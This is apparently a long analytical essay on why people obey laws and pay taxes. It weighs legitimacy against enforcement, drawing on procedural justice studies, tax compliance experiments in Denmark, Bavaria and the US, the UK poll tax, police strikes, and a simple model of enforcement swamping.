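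In a group of 200 people where half regard the law as legitimate and half comply with it, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57 of the 100 who regard it as legitimate comply, compared with 43 of the 100 who don't. If fair treatment affected compliance only through legitimacy, its effect would be smaller still, at about 0.07 (0.47 × 0.14).

The correlation between legitimacy and compliance varies considerably around these averages. In data from the European Social Survey, it was 0.17 in Ireland and Spain, 0.04 in Russia, and effectively zero in Ukraine. Among 359 Australian tax offenders whom researchers followed over time, it was 0.22.

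Studies that followed people over time deserve more weight because they can show whether belief in the law's legitimacy came before compliance or after it. In these studies, Walters and Bolger found that legitimacy still predicted compliance, and more strongly than in one-off surveys, although there were modest signs of publication bias. Fairness no longer predicted compliance directly. The legitimacy result is fairly good evidence against the idea that people simply adjust their opinions of the law to suit their behaviour. It does not rule out Nagin and Telep's explanation based on upbringing, since a strict childhood could produce both respect for the law at twenty and a clean record at twenty-one.

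Field experiments control for upbringing by changing how officers behave while leaving the public as it is. According to Walters and Bolger, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues reviewed police programmes of this kind in 2013 and found that they improved compliance, cooperation and perceptions of police fairness, but not legitimacy. David Weisburd and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomised trial published in 2022. They gave officers forty hours of training in procedural justice and assigned them to crime hot spots in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Crime incidents fell by 14 per cent relative to hot spots with officers without this training, but residents of the two sets of hot spots did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were.

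This fits poorly with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment works by increasing legitimacy. Polite officers may reduce crime for a simpler reason, such as provoking fewer confrontations. Alternatively, the surveys may have missed a change among the few residents who both met the officers and were likely to commit crimes.

Much of the newer work relies on vignettes, in which people read or watch an imaginary encounter with the police, then give their opinions. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands*, published in January 2026, notes that researchers across the world increasingly use this method to study public attitudes. Posch, in a doctoral thesis, combined data from a Scottish randomised trial with experiments on people recruited online, and concluded that procedural justice plays a central part. Such experiments can show that a description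 of fair treatment improves people's opinion of the police, but not whether it changes what they do on the road or in a shop. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that three decades of research have produced little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer will substantially improve public cooperation.

### An authority that profits from punishment

In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) used a laboratory game in which a player took the place of the police. Players acting as citizens decided how much to contribute to a public good, and the player acting as the authority could then punish one of them. The remaining citizens chose whether to help or hinder the authority. The researchers treated this choice as a measure of legitimacy that did not rely on self-reported feelings.

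In an experiment by Dickson and colleagues, some authorities received a fixed salary, while others made money from the penalties they imposed. When citizens could see what the authority was doing, they considered the salaried ones more legitimate, even after the researchers allowed for the citizens' own material incentives. Most people would probably also see a traffic officer as less legitimate if the officer kept the fines. When citizens in the experiment could see less, they gave less support to both kinds of authority. The experiment changed legitimacy by changing an institution, which surveys cannot do.

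The game measured whether bystanders helped to enforce a rule, not whether they obeyed it. Legitimacy may matter most for this kind of help. Tyler argues that people who regard the police as legitimate are more likely to report crimes, identify suspects and testify. A police force that lost public support could therefore lose much of its enforcement capacity even if it kept all its officers. In the earlier formula, legitimacy would then raise both *w*, the share of people who comply willingly, and *d*, the share of unwilling people who comply anyway.

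It also makes the effect of legitimacy on obedience harder to isolate. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy* that whatever changes people's inner motives to comply with an authority usually changes their outward incentives too. If burglary falls after a police force becomes fairer, burglars may have come to respect the law more, or their neighbours may have started calling the police, which raises the risk of being caught.

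### Is legitimacy one thing?

In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, Marquez (2015) argues that social scientists should stop using legitimacy to explain political order, because such explanations conceal very different and often inconsistent accounts of why people obey. Suppose a historian writes that a monarchy lasted three centuries because it was legitimate. The peasants may have obeyed out of religious duty, the merchants because royal courts enforced their contracts, and the nobles because each expected the others to side with the king. A new religion, a bankrupt treasury and a lost battle would each threaten a different one of these motives, and calling the monarchy legitimate does not identify which motive the others depended on.

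This complaint applies to the surveys. Walters and Bolger counted both a felt obligation to obey the law and a general trust in the legal system as legitimacy, but Levi treats them as separate. If only one of them affects behaviour, the average correlation of 0.14 is not accurate for either.

One reply is to define legitimacy more narrowly, as only the belief that a ruler or rule has a right to be obeyed. Legitimacy is then one specific mechanism among others, and it yields a distinct prediction. Tyler points out that people who hold this belief will obey a rule whatever it requires, whereas their moral values support obedience only to laws that match those values. A state can also rely on this belief without spending resources, so he expects it to matter most in a crisis, when the state is least able to punish people.

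Marquez could correctly answer that people believe in a ruler's right to rule for reasons as different as divine appointment and a fair election, and that these beliefs fail in different ways. But people also fear rulers for different reasons, and "fear" remains a useful word. His advice does rule out one common argument, which infers a government's legitimacy from its survival and then uses that legitimacy to explain the survival.

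### Obeying a law one disagrees with

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that many people obey the law simply because it is the law, whatever it requires. *How to Explain Things with Force* (Greenberg, 2016) recounts his argument in *The Force of Law* (2015) that scholars have overestimated the number who do because of a widespread confusion between doing what the law requires and doing it because the law requires it.

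Whether people obey the law because it is the law can be tested only when they see nothing wrong with the forbidden act and have no punishment to fear, like a driver at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. Schauer thought such obedience much less common than theorists suppose, and sanctions correspondingly more important. In *Do People Obey the Law?*, Schauer (2014) had already agreed with the legal scholar Laurence Claus that people are less inclined to obey authority than is usually assumed. Schauer's view is more moderate than the claim that only force matters, which hardly anyone believes. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of Schauer's book, the economist Rasmusen (2015) questions whether penalties are even the typical motive for compliance.

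Tyler accuses Schauer of winning the argument by definition. He says Schauer excludes people who obey from a sense of obligation to the law, even though they are the clearest examples of people who obey it because it is the law. If Schauer did exclude them, Tyler is right to object. But Schauer asked how often a sense of obligation leads people to obey the law against their own judgement, and people who profess that sense in a survey may never have had to do so.

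Tyler tried to answer this with the 2012 national sample. He separated acts that almost everyone condemns, such as shoplifting and making false insurance claims, from speeding and littering, which fewer people condemn. As Schauer would expect, expected punishment mattered more for speeding and littering, with an average correlation of 0.16 in absolute value against 0.07 for the other acts. Legitimacy mattered about equally for both groups, at 0.16 and 0.14, so felt obligation still mattered where fewer people condemned the act. Tyler calls the test imperfect, and it is weak because 72 per cent of respondents still thought speeding wrong and 91 per cent thought littering wrong.

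Experiments that set the law against people's moral views come closer to what Schauer had in mind, and they support his view. People who morally agree with an act that an authority punishes come to see that authority as less legitimate and become less willing to obey the law, according to *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*. Legitimacy therefore depends more on the content of the law than Tyler supposes, and a government may lose some legitimacy each time it enforces a law that people find offensive.

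The best evidence for Tyler's view concerns orders rather than laws. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger, obedience was much higher when the orders came from a scientist at a respected university than when they came from a peer. Tyler also cites a 1989 study by Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton about the massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968. In a national sample of Americans, 51 per cent said they would shoot civilians in that situation if ordered to, and 67 per cent thought other people would. These answers were hypothetical, and soldiers who refuse orders can face punishment, so legitimacy is not the only possible motive. Still, the answers suggest that many people would set aside their own judgement for an authority they accept, at least when that authority is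 physically present.

Taxpayers usually disagree with the law less than the driver at the empty crossing or the soldier does. Few think they should pay nothing, but many think they should pay less than the law demands. Someone who considers £8,000 fair and receives a bill for £10,000 needs a sense of obligation, or a fear of punishment, only for the last £2,000. Schauer's doubts apply to that £2,000, and a government that loses its legitimacy might at first lose little more than that from this taxpayer.

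## How much tax is paid willingly

Tax is one of the few areas where researchers can compare what people did with exactly what the law required. Economists first assumed that people pay only out of fear, but found that most people would evade if this were true.

### Evasion as a gamble

The standard model of tax evasion dates from 1972, when the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Gary Becker's theory of crime to tax returns. In the model, a taxpayer decides how much income to report, knowing the chance that the authorities will detect any income she leaves out and the penalty she would then owe on top of the tax. Neither her conscience nor what other people pay affects her decision.

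Suppose that the chance of detection is 1 per cent and the penalty is 75 per cent of the evaded tax. Someone who evades one dollar of tax keeps it 99 times out of 100. The other time she has to pay the dollar after all, plus 75 cents. Compared with honest payment, her average gain is

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $0.75 = $0.9825,

or about 98 cents. In general, if *p* is the chance of detection and *θ* the penalty rate, evading a dollar pays on average whenever *p*(1 + *θ*) is less than 1. With a 75 per cent penalty, *p* would have to reach 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent, to deter a risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about her average gain.

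Ordinary caution makes little difference. A woman who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000 in tax has $40,000 left if she pays. If she evades the whole bill, she has a 99 per cent chance of keeping $50,000 and a 1 per cent chance of ending up with $32,500. She would have to be very afraid of the bad outcome to reject that gamble.

Most people in rich countries pay most of their tax, even though audits are rare and penalties moderate. Economists call this the compliance puzzle. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) describe three proposed explanations. The first is that third-party reporting can make detection nearly certain even when audits are rare. The second is that taxpayers overestimate the risk of being caught. The third is that people have intrinsic motives to pay, such as guilt or a sense of duty.

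Payment is willing only if the motive is intrinsic. A man who pays because he wrongly believes that audits are common is paying out of fear, and he might stop if he learned the true figure. Surveys find that people overestimate audit rates and fines, but fear would explain the honesty in the example above only if people thought the risk was 57 times as high as it is.

### Unable to cheat

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) tested the first of these answers with the help of the Danish tax agency. They drew a representative sample of about 42,800 taxpayers and randomly chose half for thorough, unannounced audits of the returns they filed in 2007. The agency did not audit the other half.

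The auditors found that people had evaded tax on only 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and pension funds reported to the state, but on 37 per cent of the income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. Because third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, the evasion that the auditors uncovered came to only about 1.8 per cent of total reported income. This low total does not by itself show that Danes were exceptionally honest.

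The 0.3 per cent is almost no evidence of how willing Danes are to pay, because employees gain nothing by underreporting a salary that their employer reports.

Some of the difference between 0.3 and 37 per cent may reflect who earns each kind of income, since people who want to cheat may prefer to work for themselves. But Kleven and colleagues found that gender, age, marital status, church membership and place of residence had very small effects on evasion compared with the presence and size of self-reported income. If culture or conscience explained most of the pattern, at least some of these traits would probably matter more.

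Danes still reported up to 63 per cent of the income that nobody else reported for them. The true share is lower, because auditors cannot trace everything. The model can explain part of this reporting without any willingness to pay, once the risk of detection depends on how much a person hides. Suppose a plumber who evades $10,000 in tax has a 5 per cent chance of detection, and that evading $11,000 would look suspicious enough to double it. With a 75 per cent penalty, his average gain is $9,125 from evading $10,000 and $9,075 from evading $11,000. He is therefore better off paying the last $1,000, even though detection is far less likely than 57 per cent, because evading it would put the other $10,000 at greater risk.

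Kleven and colleagues express this as a condition for the point at which a taxpayer stops hiding more. If *e* is the undeclared income and *p*′ is the increase in risk from each extra dollar undeclared, it can be written

(*p* + *e* × *p*′)(1 + *θ*) = 1.

When the risk is fixed, *p*′ is zero and the condition reduces to the 57 per cent threshold, but a low *p* is enough to satisfy it if the risk rises steeply.

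In the second stage of the experiment, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees before they finalised their 2008 returns. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that half of those receiving their letter would be. Both letters made people more likely to raise the income on their returns, and the certain audit had the larger effect. People who had been audited the year before also reported more income, and almost all of the increase was in income that only the taxpayer reports. The letters would have changed little if these Danes had already thought an audit very likely, so overestimated risk does not explain much of their compliance.

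### A tax that nobody enforced

Measuring how many people would pay without fear of punishment requires a tax that nobody enforces. Dwenger and colleagues studied one in a large metropolitan region of Bavaria, where Protestant church members with incomes above about €8,000 owe a local tax of €5 to €100 a year in addition to the main church tax. Each May the church district sends members a notice and a bank transfer form, and they work out their own bills. The district has the legal right to check payments against members' income tax returns, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so before the experiment.

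The researchers matched the church's records with the tax authority's. About 20 per cent of members had paid at least what they owed, and most of the rest had paid nothing.

The church then sent almost 40,000 members randomly assigned versions of the notice. One version said there would be no audits. It had only a small effect on payment, so few of the honest 20 per cent had been paying out of a mistaken fear of being caught. Other versions gave audit probabilities of up to 50 per cent. Evaders who received these paid considerably more, while members who had already been paying in full hardly reacted. The most effective version gave a 50 per cent chance of an audit for anyone who paid less than a certain amount and no chance for anyone who paid more.

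Some economists worry that threats offend willing payers and make them less willing. Dwenger and colleagues found no such effect in the published version of their study (2016). The result matters for Levi's theory, in which the state has to threaten some taxpayers without alienating the rest.

Many of those who paid gave exactly what they owed. Someone who wanted to support the parish would have no particular reason to stop at the legal amount, and someone who only wanted to feel less guilty might have paid part of it. Dwenger and colleagues therefore attribute the cluster of exact payments to a sense of duty to obey the law. Schauer doubted that many people obey a law simply because it is the law. These payers come close to doing so, but there were not many of them, and some may have agreed with the tax anyway.

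Letters that offered recognition for paying led members who already paid to give more and evaders to pay even less. The researchers suggest that thanking people makes a tax look like a request, which encourages generous people and reassures everyone else that they need not pay.

The share of people who would pay without enforcement is probably lower for a state income tax than the 20 per cent found for the church tax. The church tax is at most €100, and being honest about €50 costs a person much less than being honest about €15,000. The money mostly stays in the payer's own parish, and the church encourages people to give more than they owe. Members who object can also leave the church, though only about 1 per cent do so each year.

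Other differences point the other way. Most members belong to the church because their parents had them baptised, and some may feel little loyalty to it. The church's failure to collect may have persuaded many that the tax was optional. Levi's conditional payers, who want assurance that others will have to pay too, had none and may well have been among the 80 per cent. The local tax also provides only about 9 per cent of the parishes' revenue per member, while about 87 per cent comes from the much larger church tax that the state authorities collect for them.

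The Bavarian result suggests that some people pay tax without any threat of enforcement, and that in at least one real tax system they were a minority.

### Reminders, appeals and threats

Tax authorities in many other countries have also sent letters to encourage people to pay. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan 2024) combines the results of randomised trials from 53 papers. Its main measure is the share of taxpayers who complied at all, for instance by filing a return or making a payment.

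| Message | Added effect on the share who comply |
|---|---|
| Simple reminder | 2.7 percentage points |
| Reminder with a moral appeal or similar message | a further 1.4 points |
| Reminder with a warning about audits or fines | a further 3.2 points |

A reminder with a warning raised compliance from about 25 per cent, the rate among taxpayers who received no message, to about 31 per cent. That starting rate was low because many of the trials dealt with people already late in paying.

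The effect of reminders is easy to overlook in an argument about fear and duty. A reminder contains no threat and no moral argument, yet it was about as effective as the addition of a warning. Some people who had not paid must simply have forgotten or put it off. (A reminder from a tax office may also frighten people a little, whatever its wording.)

Warnings worked more than twice as well as moral appeals, but this doesn't mean fear is twice as important as conscience. A letter can tell someone something new about her chance of an audit, but it is much less likely to change a view of the state she has held for thirty years. Antinyan and Asatryan make a similar point. Late payers are also a poor group for studying a sense of duty, because most people who have one will already have paid.

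Even these modest estimates may be too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers had reported favourable results selectively. They also cite Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who compared trials of nudges in many fields and found that the average effect in trials by specialist government units was about one-sixth of that in academic trials.

### The poll tax

In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government accidentally ran a much harsher test of moral motives when it replaced the rates, the local property tax in England and Wales, with a poll tax. With few exceptions, every adult in a council area owed the same amount, so a cleaner owed as much as a millionaire. Many people considered this unfair and refused to pay.

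Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, collected figures from 346 councils for 1980 to 2009. They measured evasion as the share of the tax due that councils failed to collect. It averaged just under 3 per cent before the poll tax and rose to between 10 and 15 per cent while the tax was in force. In 1993 the government replaced the poll tax with the council tax, which again depends on property values. Evasion then fell gradually towards its old level over the following years, and more slowly in councils where it had been high.

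Besley and colleagues explain the delay by adding reputation to the usual motives of punishment and conscience. In their model, people are ashamed to be known as evaders, but less so when many others evaded the year before. A temporary grievance can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose that evasion is normally 3 per cent and that an unfair tax raises it to 15. If shame did not depend on past evasion, the rate would return to 3 per cent as soon as the government withdrew the tax. But if 70 per cent of the excess over 3 per cent carries over each year, evasion will be 11.4 per cent one year after the withdrawal, 8.9 after two and 7.1 after three.

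The jump in 1990 is weaker evidence than it appears. A charge on every adult fell on many people who could not easily afford it, and councils find people harder to trace than houses, so some of the unpaid tax was due to poverty or poor records rather than protest. The slow recovery is stronger evidence because the tax was on property again by then, and Besley and colleagues considered and rejected the explanation that some councils were worse at collecting. But people who had refused to pay may have learned that the consequences were milder than they had feared, which would have kept evasion high even if nobody cared about reputation.

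Even during the revolt, councils on average collected at least 85 per cent of what people owed. In the earlier example of 100 taxpayers, the loss of ten payments set off a collapse that left only 20 people paying. Britain saw no such collapse, probably because people differ in how much evasion by others they will tolerate, and because councils could still take non-payers to court. The damage in Britain was smaller, but it lasted for years after its cause was gone.

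### The American "voluntary compliance rate"

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS 2024) put the "voluntary compliance rate" at 85 per cent for the 2022 tax year, meaning that taxpayers paid on time 85 per cent of the tax they owed. The remaining $696 billion is the gross tax gap.

But this rate includes the tax that employers withhold from wages. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* breaks the figures down by type of income. The misreporting rate is 1 per cent for wages and about 55 per cent for income that third parties report little or not at all, such as some rent, farm income and the earnings of sole proprietors.

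The 85 per cent rate therefore largely reflects how Americans earn their money. If a million self-employed people took salaried jobs, the rate would rise without anyone becoming more willing to pay. The figures for income that third parties don't report to the tax authority are a better measure of willingness, because people can choose whether to declare it. They declare about 45 per cent of this income, but some of them, like the Danish plumber, do so because leaving out more would attract attention.

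The tax gap includes honest mistakes and bills that people cannot afford to pay on time, so it doesn't measure unwillingness either. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. Even the higher figure is less than half of the $696 billion gap, though the two estimates cover different years and use different methods.

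A steady compliance rate does not show that taxpayers' behaviour has stayed the same. The IRS said in 2024 that the rate had remained steady and that the growth of the tax gap did not reflect a change in behaviour. Its projection relied largely on audits for tax years 2014 to 2016 and assumed that people with a given type of income still behaved as they had then, so a decline in honesty since 2016 would barely have affected the result.

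According to the IRS, enforcement and late payments raise the share of tax that people eventually pay from 85 to 86.9 per cent. This increase leaves out whatever people pay on time because they fear an audit, so its small size does not show that enforcement hardly matters.

### When a quarter of the IRS left

The Trump administration cut the IRS workforce by 31,000 people, or 28 per cent, in 2025, according to *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (Chen 2026). Revenue reached a record that year, but this does not show that Americans pay willingly or that the government never needed so many inspectors.

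The following figures come from a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, as summarised in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
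| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |

Total revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $5.3 trillion, so enforcement brought in less than 2 per cent of it directly. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion, which was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the total. Growth in wages and prices could easily hide a loss of that size. Total revenue was 13.2 per cent higher than in 2023, but Taxgirl estimates that the increase was about 7 per cent after inflation.

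Most of the money also arrives through withholding, which requires no action by the staff who left. The increase in 2025 came from individual income taxes, which rose by $232 billion, while business income taxes fell by $79 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Withholding is itself a kind of enforcement, but it is carried out by company payroll staff, who are not included in a count of tax inspectors.

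Even some of the enforcement revenue depended little on the number of IRS employees that year. During and after the pandemic, the agency paused several automatic notices to people with unpaid tax, and it restarted them in February 2024. Its automated collection system, which handles these debts, brought in $12.7 billion in 2024 and ended that year with 4,828 employees. In 2025 it brought in $14.1 billion and ended the year with 2,857. The inspector general warned against treating this as simply a gain in productivity, because many of the employees who left during 2025 had already worked on that year's cases, and the restarted notices had produced a supply of easy ones.

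Collecting a known debt is also much easier than finding hidden income. Under-reporting makes up 77 per cent of the gross tax gap, and finding it often requires an auditor. Audits take years to finish, so most of the audit revenue in 2025 came from work that began before the cuts. The number of new audits is a better measure of the cuts' effect. The IRS started about 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The division for small businesses and the self-employed, whose income is the easiest to hide, started no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*.

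Taxpayers also take time to notice that there are fewer inspectors. In Denmark, an audit led people to declare more the following year. If Americans behave similarly, the drop in new IRS audits in 2025 will reduce honest reporting in later years, and much of the loss will come from people the agency never contacts.

The most recent figures do not yet show a decline. The IRS collected about $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *Financial Audit* (November 2026). That was nearly 5 per cent more than the year before, again without adjusting for inflation, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026). Treasury officials told Reuters in the spring that enforcement revenue had risen by 12 per cent in the first five months of that fiscal year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job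 cuts, IRS data shows*. Estimated enforcement spending for the year was $5.1 billion, 29 per cent less than in 2025, according to Taxgirl.

However, the agency needed to replace some of the staff it had lost. Chen reports that it began hiring again in August 2025 and later moved about 1,200 information technology and human resources employees to processing returns and helping taxpayers. These jobs were mostly clerical rather than enforcement, but even a computerized tax system needs people to deal with paper returns, disputed identities and taxpayers who do not understand their bills. The average time to process a paper return rose from 27 days in fiscal 2024 to 36 in fiscal 2025.

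A new estimate of the tax gap would be more useful than another revenue total. The IRS planned to publish one in autumn 2025 but had not done so by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). It would cover only the 2023 tax year, before the cuts, and Johnson wants it mainly as a baseline for judging what happened afterwards.

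If the cuts have an effect, it should appear first among landlords, sole proprietors and others whose income nobody else reports. They could declare less each year while tax on wages kept total revenue at record levels. But researchers could not tell from that decline how much was due to less fear of enforcement and how much to less trust in other taxpayers, since the two usually change together.

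## How much enforcement an unwilling population requires

The IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, but most taxpayers had no way of noticing. Police forces have occasionally stopped work almost overnight, and the whole city knew about it. People's opinion of their government can't have changed much in a day, so enforcement had been preventing whatever they started doing once the police were gone.

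### When the police stopped work

On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark disbanded the Danish police, arrested 1,967 officers and sent them to concentration camps in Germany, where more than 90 died, according to The Copenhagen Post's *September 19 police are arrested* (2014). The Germans did not try to replace the force, and by November robberies were increasing, as Trolle (1945) recorded in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi*, a book about the seven months without police.

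Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, concluded that removing the police allowed crime to rise and reduced the share of crimes solved. Convictions from those months are therefore a poor measure of how many offences people committed. The missing police also cannot account for all the lawlessness of that winter, because the occupation itself affected crime. Sofie Lene Bak writes that crime rose far more dramatically than it had during the First World War, and among all age groups.

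Montreal's police and firefighters went on strike on 7 October 1969. The first bank had been robbed by 11:20 that morning, according to Time's *City Without Cops*, and by noon shops were closing. A press report from the time, held in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, recorded at least 19 hold-ups and 10 bank robberies within a few hours. That evening, taxi drivers who resented a limousine company's airport franchise led a crowd of several hundred in storming its garage. Rioters then moved downtown, burning and looting.

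The disorder during Montreal's police strike lasted about 16 hours. It left one police officer dead, about 30 people injured and about $2 million of damage, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, and the province had to call in the army. Montreal already suffered from bank robberies and terrorist bombings, and the taxi drivers' grievance was older than the strike. The absence of the police gave people who already had motives an opportunity to act on them.

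The military police of Espírito Santo in Brazil, who patrol the state's streets, stopped work for 21 days in February 2017. The constitution forbids them to strike, so their wives, mothers and daughters stood in front of the barracks gates to keep patrols from leaving. Robberies, thefts, looting and homicides rose dramatically, according to Bachett and Caruso's *Greves policiais*. A police union counted 149 murders by 15 February, and 85 of the dead were men from the poorer suburbs around the state capital (Dolzan 2017).

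A count of murders during a police strike includes those that would have happened anyway. In *Less Policing, More Violence*, Guerra (2022) accounted for this in two other Brazilian strikes, in Ceará and Bahia around the start of 2012, by comparing daily crime there with that in a control group of nearby states.

| Offence | Ceará: 6 days, 70 to 90 per cent fewer officers on the streets | Bahia: 12 days, 30 to 50 per cent fewer |
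|---|---|---|
| Murder | +147% | +77% |
| Robbery | +214% | +42% |
| Vehicle robbery | +533% | +94% |
| Theft | no clear change | −16% |
| Vehicle theft | no clear change | no clear change |
| Sexual assault | no clear change | no clear change |

Vehicle robbery, in which the robber forces a driver to hand over the car, rose more than sixfold in Ceará, while theft of unattended cars hardly changed. A passing patrol can interrupt a robbery, but someone stealing a parked car at night rarely meets a patrol even when the police are not on strike. Theft may also have risen more than reports show, because people have less reason to report a theft when the police are not working.

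Much of the killing in such strikes is gang warfare. In *When the State steps down*, Mancha (2022) examined 29 strikes by Brazil's military police since 2000 and found that they raised homicides by 45 per cent. During a 2020 strike in the city of Fortaleza, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase in deaths in districts that two gangs were fighting over. Mancha argues that attacking becomes easier for both gangs when the police leave, and that neither can trust the other to hold back. A town without gangs might therefore see a much smaller rise. Strikes by the civil police, who investigate crimes but do not patrol, had no visible effect on the average number of homicides, so patrols seem to matter more than detectives, at least over a few days.

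These percentages are large, but the number of people behind them is small. Guerra's estimates for Ceará imply about 900 extra recorded robberies over the six days, or one for every 10,000 of the state's roughly nine million residents. Even if victims reported only one robbery in ten, nearly all residents still committed no robberies while the police were away.

In the earlier formula, a police strike lowers *d*, the share of unwilling people who comply anyway, and leaves *w*, the willing share, almost unchanged. It shows how a mostly willing population behaves without enforcement, which is nearly the reverse of the problem facing a government that has lost its people's goodwill but kept its police. Laws against murder and robbery also have moral support of their own, as Nagin and Telep pointed out, while taxes and conscription have less. A short strike may exaggerate the effect of losing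 the police permanently, because robbers who expect the police to return soon have a reason to act quickly. It could also understate the effect, because six days gives honest people little time to form new habits.

### Police numbers and crime

Smaller changes in police numbers are more common than strikes, but their effect is harder to measure. Cities with high crime tend to hire more officers, so simply comparing cities can make police look ineffective. Economists therefore look for changes in policing unrelated to local crime. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok used terrorism alerts, which put more police on the streets of Washington, DC. Mancha reports that robbery and theft fell in the reinforced areas, but homicide did not fall significantly.

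Other studies report elasticities, the percentage change in crime for each 1 per cent change in police. According to Guerra, a 2018 study by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found elasticities of −0.61 for murder and −0.57 for robbery, so 10 per cent more police would mean about 6 per cent less of each. A 2019 study by Steven Mello found −0.11 for murder and −1.9 for robbery. The estimates vary widely, but all those Guerra lists are negative.

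Guerra's own figures for Ceará are at least −1.63 and −2.37, larger in magnitude than any of the earlier ones, although the number of officers who stayed off the streets is uncertain. He suggests that losing police affects crime more than gaining them does. This would make sense if crime leads to more crime once there are too few officers to deal with it. In that case, an elasticity from a city that hired a few more officers would poorly predict what happens when most of the population stops obeying.

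### Enforcement swamping

Enforcement swamping occurs when there are more violations than enforcers can handle, which lowers each violator's risk of punishment. Kleiman (2005) illustrated it in *When Brute Force Fails* with a thousand commuters who have no scruples about parking illegally. Each can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and the only attendant can write 100 tickets a day.

Either order or mass violation can last, as in the earlier example of the town whose police could handle ten cases a year. If everyone parks illegally, each person loses only $3 on average, but anyone who parks illegally alone is certain to pay $30. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where each has a one in three chance of being fined and so loses $10 on average.

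Kleiman proposes a temporary surge in enforcement. Four attendants can ticket 40 per cent of the cars, which raises the average cost of illegal parking to $12. As some commuters stop parking illegally, the risk of a ticket rises for the rest, who then stop too. Three of the attendants can then move to another car park, because one is enough where hardly anyone breaks the rule. Kleiman concedes that the commuters could overwhelm the lone attendant again if they all agreed to park illegally on the same day, but he thinks offenders seldom coordinate so deliberately.

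### A thousand subjects

All of Kleiman's commuters gain the same $10 from illegal parking. In a real population, some people want to break a rule much more than others, so suppose that *N* people are tempted and that their gains from violating are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The penalty is 10. Enforcers can punish *E* people per period and choose them at random from the *V* violators, so each violator's chance of being punished is *E*/*V*, or 1 if *V* is smaller than *E*.

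People violate if their gain is more than the risk multiplied by 10. At a risk of 30 per cent, this means everyone who would gain more than 3, or 70 per cent of those tempted. The number of violators is therefore steady when

*V* = *N*(1 − *E*/*V*),

which rearranges to

*E* = *V*(1 − *V*/*N*).

This second form gives the number of punishments needed to hold violations at a given level. The numbers for 1,000 tempted people are as follows.

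| Violators | Risk that keeps the number there | Punishments required |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 700 | 30% | 210 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 |

The requirement peaks when half of the *N* tempted people violate and each faces a one-half risk of punishment, which means punishing *N*/4 people. If enforcers can punish more than this, mass violation cannot last, because at any level of violation the risk is higher than some violators will accept, and each one who stops raises the risk for the others. If enforcers can punish fewer than *N*/4, some level of mass violation can last indefinitely.

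Suppose 800 of 1,000 people are willing to comply. Then *N* is 200 and the threshold is 50, so a capacity of 60 is enough. Even if all 200 violated at once, they would face a 30 per cent risk, and only 140 would find it worth violating again. If each round of violators reacts to the risk in the previous round, the number falls to 114, then 95, 74, 37 and zero.

If all 1,000 people become unwilling, the threshold rises to 250, about 4.2 times the capacity of 60. Order can still hold, because a capacity of 60 makes punishment certain for a few dozen violators and small outbreaks die away. Solving the equation for *E* = 60 gives two values of *V*, about 64 and about 936, and the lower one is the tipping point. If 70 people violate in one period, 143 violate in the next, then 580, 897 and 933, and the number settles at about 936. By then the risk of punishment is only 6.4 per cent, and the only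 people who still comply are the 64 or so with almost nothing to gain from violating.

The government would see no violations before the outbreak, whether 800 of its subjects were willing to comply or none were. But without willing subjects, it loses its protection against shocks. If 800 are willing, order recovers from anything the other 200 do, whereas if none are, an outbreak of 65 people is enough to end it.

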